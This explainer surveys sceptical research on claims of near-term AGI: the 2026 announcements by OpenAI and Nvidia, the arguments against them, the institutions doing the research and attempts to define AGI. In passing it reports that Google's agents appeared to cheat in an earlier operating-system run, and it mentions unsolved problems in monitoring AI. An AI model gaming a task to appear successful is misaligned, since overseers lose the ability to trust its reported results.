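# Sceptical research on claims about near-term artificial general intelligence

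## What is claimed about near-term AGI, and what do sceptics dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. It has no exact definition and no agreed test. In the 1990s, when AI was out of fashion, only a few researchers pursued the idea. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that if you talked about building thinking machines then, "people thought you were a nutcase." By 2026 the heads of some of the world's largest technology companies were saying that AGI had arrived or soon would. Some economists, computer scientists and other researchers dispute this. In this debate, a sceptic is anyone who disputes that AGI is near, has arrived or is a meaningful idea, whatever their view of AI's dangers.

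The argument intensified in September 2026. On the 3rd, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra might turn out to mark the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further, writing on X that "AGI has arrived" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

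Brockman hedged his claim heavily. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, he answered that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). The company's written announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, mentions AGI only in a stock phrase about OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently described AGI on a podcast as "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

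Huang had declared AGI twice before, by the count of Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March he offered a criterion, the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but in September he gave none. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, looked for a definition or test behind the two men's statements and found neither (*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

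### Here, near and transformative

Talk of this kind runs together three claims that need quite different evidence.

"AGI is here" is a claim about an existing machine, so people could settle it now by testing that machine, if they agreed on the test.

"AGI will come within a few years" is a forecast, which researchers in the field call a timeline. Altman made one in September 2025, when he told a German newspaper that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that could do things people cannot (Fortune, 2025). Nobody can check such a forecast against an existing machine, so the evidence has to come from past trends and an explanation of why they should continue.

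The claim that AGI will transform society soon after it arrives assumes that firms, workers, laws and habits will change quickly. Even if a machine could pass every test of intelligence, the economy could take decades to reorganise around it.

People combine these claims in different ways. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived years ago with the first AI models that could handle language, which Musser calls "barely articulate". On that view, ordinary life could carry on much as before after AGI arrived. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, takes nearly the opposite position. He told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", yet he expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard. Calling one a believer and the other a sceptic would hide most of what they disagree about.

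### How the systems work and what they can do

Most of the systems in dispute are built around a large language model, or LLM. Developers build one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, to predict the next word in a passage of text. To do this well, the network has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

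An LLM alone only produces text. An agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model receives a picture or description of the screen, chooses an action, gets back the result and chooses again. Software called a harness carries out the actions, feeds information to the model and stores notes. One model built for this is Astra, which OpenAI designed to work across websites, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as an office worker would, without a custom connection to each one (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

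Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are easiest to build from verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically, for example by running tests on a program. Open-ended tasks, such as running a research project or advising a client, have no fixed measure of success, so an expert has to judge the result. Much of the dispute over AGI is about how well success at verifiable tasks predicts success at open-ended ones.

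That question matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which then does that research better still. If the loop closes, progress could speed up sharply, and even short timelines might prove too long. According to The Decoder, OpenAI aims to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by early 2028. Fried noted at Astra's launch that OpenAI had told reporters it was the company's first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. That is some way short of a closed loop, since people still set the goals and run the project.

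As of December 2026, the best models can do a wide range of professional work on a computer. They write software, format legal contracts, lay out circuit boards and draft tax returns. They also produce new mathematics. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, as relayed by the AGI Society, an unreleased model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then put it into machine-checkable form and verified it. But the models cannot yet take over a long, messy job and reliably finish it unsupervised. On AutomationBench, a test of computer workflows from various professions, Astra scored 41%, the best result on record at its release, though later models may well have passed it. Halperin asked an older model, GPT-5.6, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify.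 It managed, but he told Roytburg that he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours." This is only one anecdote, but both camps have to explain why models that produce brilliant results still need tedious supervision.

### Five grounds for doubt

**The concept is unclear.** Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans OpenAI meant by "generally smarter than humans", smarter at what, and with the help of which tools. The two companies behind the September announcements define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, while Nvidia has talked about professional exams. Johnson does not accept that Astra is AGI, since she thinks nobody has a stable enough definition to judge it by. This is a strong objection to Huang's sentence, but a sceptic who relies on it can't also confidently deny that Astra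 is AGI or claim that AGI is decades off.

**Sceptics argue that the tests mislead.** Brockman emphasised Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goal. He declared the benchmark saturated, meaning that the best systems now score too high for it to distinguish between them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published a near-perfect score with a harness suited to OpenAI's model and a much lower one with its standard harness, and added that it was not claiming AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark covers only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems. He also confidently predicted that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at." Johnson makes the more durable point that a high score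 establishes strong performance on the benchmark but leaves open whether the system has crossed into a different category. A sceptic can make this argument while accepting every figure OpenAI published.

**The extrapolations are weak.** Huang's post included a short trend line: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years." (The model o1, from 2024, was OpenAI's first to work through problems at length before answering.) The dates are right. But to predict a date for AGI from such a trend, a forecaster has to assume that improvement will continue at the same pace, that the trend measures what AGI requires, and that the level needed for AGI is known. Each assumption can fail while the other two hold. For instance, money or chips might run short, or progress might stay fast on verifiable tasks and lag on everything else. Forecasters who rely on trends can reasonably reply that a curve that has held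 up for years is better evidence than a hunch that it is about to bend. Sceptics therefore need to give a reason why this curve should bend or why it measures the wrong thing.

**Present methods lack something.** Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, a longtime AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet first. He told Musser that it would be "much more compact than us" and would learn and reason better despite having read far less. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas counters that language is a special task, because a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of requests and call on other programs where it is weak. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Bach's objection is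 about how efficiently a machine learns, but an inefficient learner could still end up doing most of the work that people do. His objection therefore matters much more if AGI means learning as people do than if it means doing their work.

**Even good technology takes time to spread into everyday use**, a process economists call diffusion. Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese summary of an August 2026 interview, reports that Altman had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry in 2023. He said it didn't because the economy has enormous inertia, with people still buying from the same companies and using the same tools. He admitted that he still copies and pastes by hand, despite having an AI tool that should have changed how he uses a computer.

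Halperin uses real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to gauge what investors make of these claims. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so real rates should rise before the riches arrive. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates. The growth of 5% or 10% or more that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, have talked about would therefore put real rates somewhere near 10%. Real rates have climbed three to four points since 2021, and Halperin credits part of the rise to spending on AI infrastructure, but they remain far below that level and Astra's release barely moved them. He also pointed Roytburg to work by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds (Treasuries)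 tend to drop when a big new model comes out, typically by a little over 0.1 points, and take weeks to recover. Halperin interprets this as disappointment, but it might also reflect fear, since frightened investors buy Treasuries and push the yields down. Markets can also be wrong. Taken at face value, the evidence counts against an imminent economic explosion, but it doesn't address whether some machine already qualifies as AGI.

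### Motive and fear

Sceptics also make a blunter charge, that the people announcing AGI profit from doing so. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of the AI industry, responded to Huang's post by asking whether he had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly did, because Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang also mentioned the next 400,000 chips in the same post. Talk of AGI has helped OpenAI raise billions too, according to Fortune (August 2025). Financial interests this large are a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but they don't make the claim false.

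People who doubt that AGI is near can still worry about AI. Marcus disputes that AGI is close, but in March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Two months later he told a US Senate hearing that such systems should pass a safety review before wide release, as medicines do. He worries that unreliable systems used by millions of people can do a lot of damage even if they fall short of AGI.

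Huang, by contrast, thinks AGI has arrived, and he responded with congratulations and more chips. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for "extreme caution". He argued that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. The Next Web pointed out that Pachocki runs the research that produced the model Huang was celebrating.

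## Which institutions do this research, and who pays for them?

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, later recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess the AI programme that Simon and Allen Newell headed there. According to Brey (2001), the contact came through Dreyfus's brother, a computer specialist at RAND. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that dramatic early success had been followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Newell and Simon's chess program, for instance, had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver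 from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He was right about Simon's timetable. He also argued that digital computers could not cope with ordinary language, and would not get far with chess, because they lacked human abilities such as tolerating ambiguity, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and language models now translate well on digital chips. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long and irritable reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on Dreyfus's treatment of Simon.

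Britain's Science Research Council, a funding body, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, so its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's view. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), which also printed comments by Stuart Sutherland and others, he wrote that most people in the field admitted to disappointment with its first 25 years. He put much of this down to the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows so fast that extra computing power hardly helps. Even so, some respected scientists had written to him that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance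 with the field. The British academic establishment nevertheless lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Dreyfus and Lighthill each wrote a single report as individuals, but researchers later founded permanent institutes, including Data & Society in 2014, the AI Now Institute in 2017 and the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021. These institutes have studied the effects of technology already in use more than whether AGI is near.

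### STABL

The newest organisation is the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a research non-profit that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced on 10 November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy, where Sayash Kapoor has been a doctoral candidate, according to the *About us* page of their newsletter. Rishi Bommasani was the lead author of the 2021 Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model" for large, general AI models.

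They set out four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's capabilities will.
- Institutions, meaning the established ways of organising knowledge, work and government, keep society stable in a turbulent period, but they need serious reform to go on doing their job.
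- Society needs a broad set of defences against AI's risks. Alignment, which means getting models to act as their developers intend, is only one part. Resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, is the most neglected part and should become central.

The founders expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they disagree with the AI laboratories about how directly those capabilities change the world.

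Kapoor and colleagues also draw a chart. The vertical axis is how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis is how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. At the top left are people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism and attribute it to many AI chief executives, who talk of fitting a century of progress into a few years. They put some of the industry's strongest critics in the same corner, because critics who see slower capability growth as the main way to keep society safe also assume that capabilities decide nearly everything.

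The group at the bottom right treats existing professions, organisations and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. The founders think this group is good at spotting bottlenecks, and they agree that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they think the group obstructs progress once preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

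STABL places itself at the top right of the chart, with those who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. It says few others work there.

The chart makes a useful distinction, but it's less fair as a map of the founders' opponents. The axes measure what people believe, but the description of the bottom right is largely about what they want. Someone could think AI is transformative, know that hospitals and courts change slowly, and still want to protect those institutions or slow the laboratories down. That person would be at the top right according to the axes, next to STABL, but in one of the two rejected corners according to the descriptions.

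Medicine is the founders' main example of how they want to work. A technological determinist says that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. A critic replies that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but the real delay is in clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the critic but think the analysis should go further. They want to know whether testing could be faster, what prevents drugs from being tested by computer simulation, and how regulators might have to change. This separates them from sceptics who treat a bottleneck as a reason to stop worrying about AI or hoping for its benefits. If such reforms succeed, they will also weaken the group's own prediction that AI will spread slowly.

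The research agenda has four directions. The first is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, on which many forecasts of explosive progress depend. Most tests of AI's research ability use verifiable tasks, and the founders acknowledge rapid progress on these. They believe a gap is opening between performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones, and plan to test this with CRUX, a series of experiments in which agents attempt long, messy projects. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents produced. The founders intend to repeat the tests regularly with newer models and better harnesses, which is important because models change every few months.

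The rest of the agenda concerns what happens after people start using AI. STABL plans to measure specific benefits and harms, study disruption in labour markets and elsewhere, and propose ways to make society more resilient and revive its institutions. It also plans to argue publicly for ways of reducing risk beyond aligning models and beyond non-proliferation, which means limiting who can get dangerous capabilities. That makes it an advocate as well as a research group. Its founders published their conclusions about institutions and resilience before the lab had produced much evidence of its own, which is relevant to interpreting its measurements. Because those conclusions are public, outsiders can check later whether the lab's results ever contradict them.

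### The Princeton group

STABL grew out of several years of work at Princeton. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a newsletter called AI Snake Oil, mostly about the failings of AI products already on sale. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published their long essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they argued that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. The response surprised them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) said the essay had quickly become the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed the newsletter after it, turned from current products to the medium-term future, and began a book for publication in 2027.

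The same guide is the clearest case in this debate of people refusing to be called sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they did not mean "nothing to see here, move along" by "normal", and they half regretted the word. Many people found GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a letdown and took this as support for the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new supporters that they might not have understood it. Their argument is about the many steps between a better model and a changed society, so a disappointing or impressive model is not evidence either way. This makes the position more robust than ordinary scepticism about AI, though also harder to prove wrong.

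The group typically publishes quick, detailed checks of companies' claims. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Within days Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor and three co-authors published a detailed critique in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. Halfway through its post, Google disclosed that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. It reported that the final run needed no human guidance or corrections, but did not define guidance or say how many attempts had come before. In an earlier run the agents had appeared to cheat. Toy operating systems are also a common undergraduate exercise, with many finished examples online, and Google had not reported checking whether the agents had copied one. Outsiders could not check either, because Google had not released the prompt, code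 or logs.

This shows that Google's evidence was thin, but not that the agents failed, and the authors didn't claim they had. They credited Google with publishing the exact cost ($916.92) and the amount of text the models had processed, and they counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. The Berkman Klein Center's page *Sayash Kapoor* lists similar work from early 2026, including a paper proposing a new way to evaluate the reliability of agents and an article with Justin Curl on three bottlenecks between better AI and better access to legal help.

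The group's position is harder to defend on safety. Also in May, Kapoor and Narayanan answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of slow economic change but thought AI's risks might justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing dangerous products. They conceded that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore has to rest on whether defenders gain more than attackers from a new capability and whether society invests in resilience.

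They then objected to restrictions that act before any harm has appeared, burden toolmakers instead of people who misuse the tools, or bypass normal lawmaking. They argued that nuclear non-proliferation worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no comparable physical choke point and rivals can catch up within months. That is a serious argument against relying on bans alone. But they also admitted that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience, so the defence they prefer is still largely missing.

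Another Princeton group, the AI and Society Lab in the sociology department, has a similar complaint. It says that "we are having the wrong nightmares about artificial intelligence", and that AI may cause social havoc well before it displaces people from most jobs, even if it never does. It thinks people close to a new technology tend to misjudge its effects at first because they focus on changes to individuals. Like STABL, it says many of the risks of powerful AI deserve attention.

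### Institutes that study harm and power

The oldest of these bodies is Data & Society, which the researcher danah boyd founded in New York in 2014, before there was much public talk of AGI. Its researchers do a lot of fieldwork. In a 2019 study, Alexandra Mateescu and Madeleine Clare Elish looked at farms and at supermarkets with self-checkout machines, and described the unnoticed human work that made the new technology function. Such research provides little evidence about whether AGI is possible, but it helps explain why a machine that performs well in a demonstration might change a workplace less than expected.

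Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017, and it later became independent. It works mainly on public policy. Its *Research Archives* sort publications under twelve headings, including labour, biometrics, climate, healthcare, safety and security, and markets and competition, but there is no heading for AGI. In May 2026 it announced more work on healthcare, and in July it published a paper on how AI agents meant to defend computer systems can add to cyber risks. On AGI, it is mostly interested in who gains power from the idea. It would probably land towards the bottom right of STABL's chart, which seems a little unfair, since much of its work is meant to change how the technology industry operates rather than preserve things as they are.

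Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. DAIR has studied the people who label data for AI companies and has used satellite images to trace the legacy of apartheid in South African towns. It is the most hostile of these institutions to the pursuit of AGI. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have argued that this pursuit has its roots in ideologies descended from eugenics. The history of an idea can explain why people find it attractive, but it isn't evidence of whether a machine will soon do most office work. DAIR's Alex Hanna also wrote a book with the linguist Emily Bender called *The AI Con*.

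### Scientists who study intelligence

The ARC Prize Foundation fits awkwardly in a list of sceptics, because its founders are trying to build AGI. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system could learn a new rule from a few examples. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a prize for open solutions, and the following year they turned the project into a non-profit foundation. The foundation wants AGI to arrive and describes its benchmarks as a guide towards it. Chollet and Knoop also started a company, Ndea, to build AGI by a different route from the big laboratories. This section includes the foundation because its tests have repeatedly exposed weaknesses in leading models and because it declined to call Astra AGI.

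The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest lead this research at Radboud University in the Netherlands. In 2024, they and several co-authors published a mathematical argument that no feasible amount of computing could produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. If the proof applied to real AI systems, it would make most of the other arguments in this field unnecessary, but some computer scientists dispute its assumptions. Van Rooij and Guest also campaign against the uncritical use of AI products in universities. They see the two efforts as connected because they want AI to be a tool for understanding the mind rather than a substitute for it.

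Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, is more cautious. Her group slightly changes the problems in a test that a model has apparently passed, to see whether the model was using the underlying idea or a shortcut. For example, she and her colleagues built puzzles in the style of ARC, grouped around simple concepts such as "inside" and "above", and gave them to people and models. Results of this kind date quickly as models improve, but anyone can apply the method again to the next model.

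### A rival company and a lone critic

Yann LeCun is one of the most prominent people who doubt that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and he ran AI research at Meta for years. In late 2025 he left to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, in Paris. The company builds world models, which learn to predict how situations will change and how actions will affect them, mostly from video and other sensory data. LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, but he expects machines to surpass people eventually. He disagrees with OpenAI about method, and about timing only because he thinks the wrong method wastes time.

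Gary Marcus works without an institute. He is an emeritus professor at New York University who writes books and a widely read newsletter, and he has argued since long before ChatGPT that neural networks must be combined with explicit rules and symbols. He too has been in business, and sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016. Working alone lets him respond within hours to posts like Huang's. It also means he produces mostly commentary and far fewer experiments than a laboratory would, so readers often have to read the studies he discusses to judge his claims.

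### Who pays

The table lists the main sources of support and some recorded sums. The sums cover different things, such as a launch grant or a prize fund, so they can't be used to rank the institutions by size.

| Body | Began | Leading figures | Main output | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STABL | 2026 | Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan | Tests of agents, policy research | Non-profit |
| Princeton group | Essay in 2025, newsletter earlier | Narayanan, Kapoor | Essays, papers, checks on company claims | University |
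| ARC Prize Foundation | Prize in 2024, foundation in 2025 | Chollet, Knoop | Benchmarks and contests | Non-profit; more than $1 million in prizes on offer in 2024 |
| AI Now Institute | 2017 | Founders: Crawford, Whittaker | Policy research | Non-profit |
| DAIR | 2021 | Gebru, Hanna | Research with affected communities, criticism of AGI | $3.7 million from foundations at launch |
| Data & Society | 2014 | Founder: boyd | Fieldwork and policy research | Non-profit; early money from Microsoft |
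| Radboud group | No single date | Van Rooij, Guest | Theory of cognition and computation | Dutch university |
| Mitchell's group | No single date | Mitchell | Experiments on reasoning in models | Santa Fe Institute; research grants |
| AMI Labs | 2025 | LeCun | World models | About $1 billion from investors in 2026 |
| Gary Marcus | No single date | Marcus | Newsletter and books | Independent |

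The Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center funded DAIR's launch. These large charities have an interest in inequality and civil rights, which fits DAIR's choice of subjects. Funders' priorities can shape which questions an institute asks without dictating its answers, which may partly explain why several of these institutions know more about surveillance and working conditions than about whether models can do research. STABL went public less than a month before December 2026, so it has probably not filed annual accounts showing where its money comes from.

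Sceptical research receives far less money than AI companies do. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is about 8,000 times what DAIR had at its launch. Long experiments with the best agents are expensive, and a small non-profit can't afford to repeat them hundreds of times. Sceptical researchers therefore depend a good deal on what companies choose to disclose, as the Princeton group did with Google's operating system.

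AMI Labs is the major exception, with more than 250 times the money DAIR launched with. Marcus's question about Huang's financial incentives applies equally to LeCun, whose investors stand to gain if language models stop improving and world models don't. LeCun was already criticising language models well before he had a company to promote, while he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them. His criticisms are therefore hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, but his claims for world models need independent testing as much as OpenAI's claims for Astra do.

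## Can AGI be defined well enough to say whether it is near?

Independent testing for AGI requires a clear definition of it. Around 2001, some researchers felt that "artificial intelligence" had become broad enough to include even spam filters, and planned a book about machines with general ability. Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" as the title, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. A few years later, the physicist Mark Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used the phrase in 1997, which had gone unnoticed. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and has helped write two of its attempts to define the term.

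### The case against the goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field would choose better goals if it stopped aiming for AGI. They describe six "traps" that also exist elsewhere in AI research, and claim that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

- *Illusion of consensus.* People share a word and assume they share a goal. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, promised Donald Trump AGI within his presidential term. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, a co-author (and not the Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute), told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that she wondered what people thought Son was talking about.
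- *Supercharging bad science.* If nobody has specified what an experiment would have to show, almost any result can count as progress. One research team built a model that linked objects in a picture to their wider setting, and presented this as evidence of "imagination".
- *Presuming value-neutrality.* Any definition of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having. Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence", a mathematical measure of how well an agent achieves goals across many environments, leaves that judgement unexamined.
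- *Goal lottery.* Luck or money can settle what a field pursues. Neural networks revived in the 2010s largely because chips that suited them happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think financial incentives, more than scientific merit, explain the appeal of defining AGI by economic value.
- *Generality debt.* Builders who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under its expected operating conditions, but a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment" has none. The paper lists eight things that "general" might mean, including handling many kinds of data and doing things that surprise people.
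- *Normalised exclusion.* The people affected, and experts from other fields, get little say in the goals. News stories often repeat claims that AI could replace the experts in some profession without asking any of those experts. Mitchell used to work on assistive technology, where the aim is to help the user, and thinks the pursuit of AGI pushes such work aside.

These arguments are mostly about what researchers should want. AGI could arrive soon even if the process of developing it excluded nearly everyone. The illusion of consensus and generality debt are more relevant to timing, because a predicted date can't be tested unless the forecaster can say what would count as AGI.

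Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that defining AGI better might work, but they want many specific goals instead of one large one, and they doubt that careful definitions can overcome the term's utopian and apocalyptic associations. They don't object to a term merely because its meaning is contested, and they consider some of the disagreement about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean to be healthy.

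The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even the broader term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In the 1950s, John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label to tie together the varied problems in their grant proposal and set them apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. The label now covers chess programs, protein-structure prediction, face matching and chatbots. Bender thinks that grouping these separate, purpose-built systems creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly.

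That describes her examples fairly, but it is less convincing as a description of Astra, a single model that can write software, operate a spreadsheet and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Combining the achievements of different systems can still mislead. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for instance, came from an unreleased model. The AGI Society therefore cautions that Astra may not be able to do everything that several systems have done between them.

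Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told TechCrunch that AGI is too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". This is true of the term when it is left undefined, but less clearly true of the more careful definitions.

### Work, levels and abilities

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, identifies three conditions in this definition: a wide range of work, better performance than people, and a high degree of autonomy. It doesn't require consciousness or humanlike thought. In principle, an economist could list the tasks people are paid for and test a machine on each. But "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and the list would keep changing, because work that a machine does for almost nothing may no longer be economically valuable.

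OpenAI once had a legal reason to define AGI. Its contract with Microsoft ended Microsoft's rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI, but according to Huxiu the contract didn't define the term. In 2023 the companies added a financial trigger of around $100 billion in profits. Profit is measurable, but it is a poor sign of intelligence, since Apple has made about as much in a year by selling phones and other products. In October 2025 the companies added a panel of independent experts to check any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 they replaced the whole mechanism with fixed dates.

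The charter hasn't produced agreement within OpenAI either. Around the time of Astra's launch, Altman said the company was not quite at AGI, while its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was 80% of the way there. Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, replaces a single threshold with a grid that rates how general a system is and how well it performs. People often confuse these two qualities. A pocket calculator, as Musser points out, is superhuman but narrow. The performance scale compares systems with people. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, and the higher levels are "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI and thought competent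 AGI was closest to what most people had meant by the term.

The grid makes disagreements easier to locate, but it doesn't include a fixed set of tasks, and the choice of tasks can decide the answer. Astra would do much better on a list heavy on mathematics than on one heavy on office administration. In March 2026 DeepMind partly addressed this with a framework of ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five it considered least well covered. According to Huxiu, DeepMind's researchers judged that leading models beat most people at mathematics and recalling facts but lagged behind them at learning from new experience and reading social situations.

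The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, which requires a system to at least equal "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The 33 co-authors, who include Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on human mental tests. A tester gives a model tasks for each ability. One common-sense question, for example, is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a model that scores 100% qualifies as AGI.

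GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories. A system could therefore score 90% without being able to learn anything lasting from its experience.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strengths hide failures like this. He uses a family of averages instead, where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores:

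M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull M down more, and as p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of all the scores multiplied together. Fourati calculates M for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

The criticism is sound, but the 24% figure is not very robust. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with one in a hundred, still a very low score for memory, would have given about 39%.

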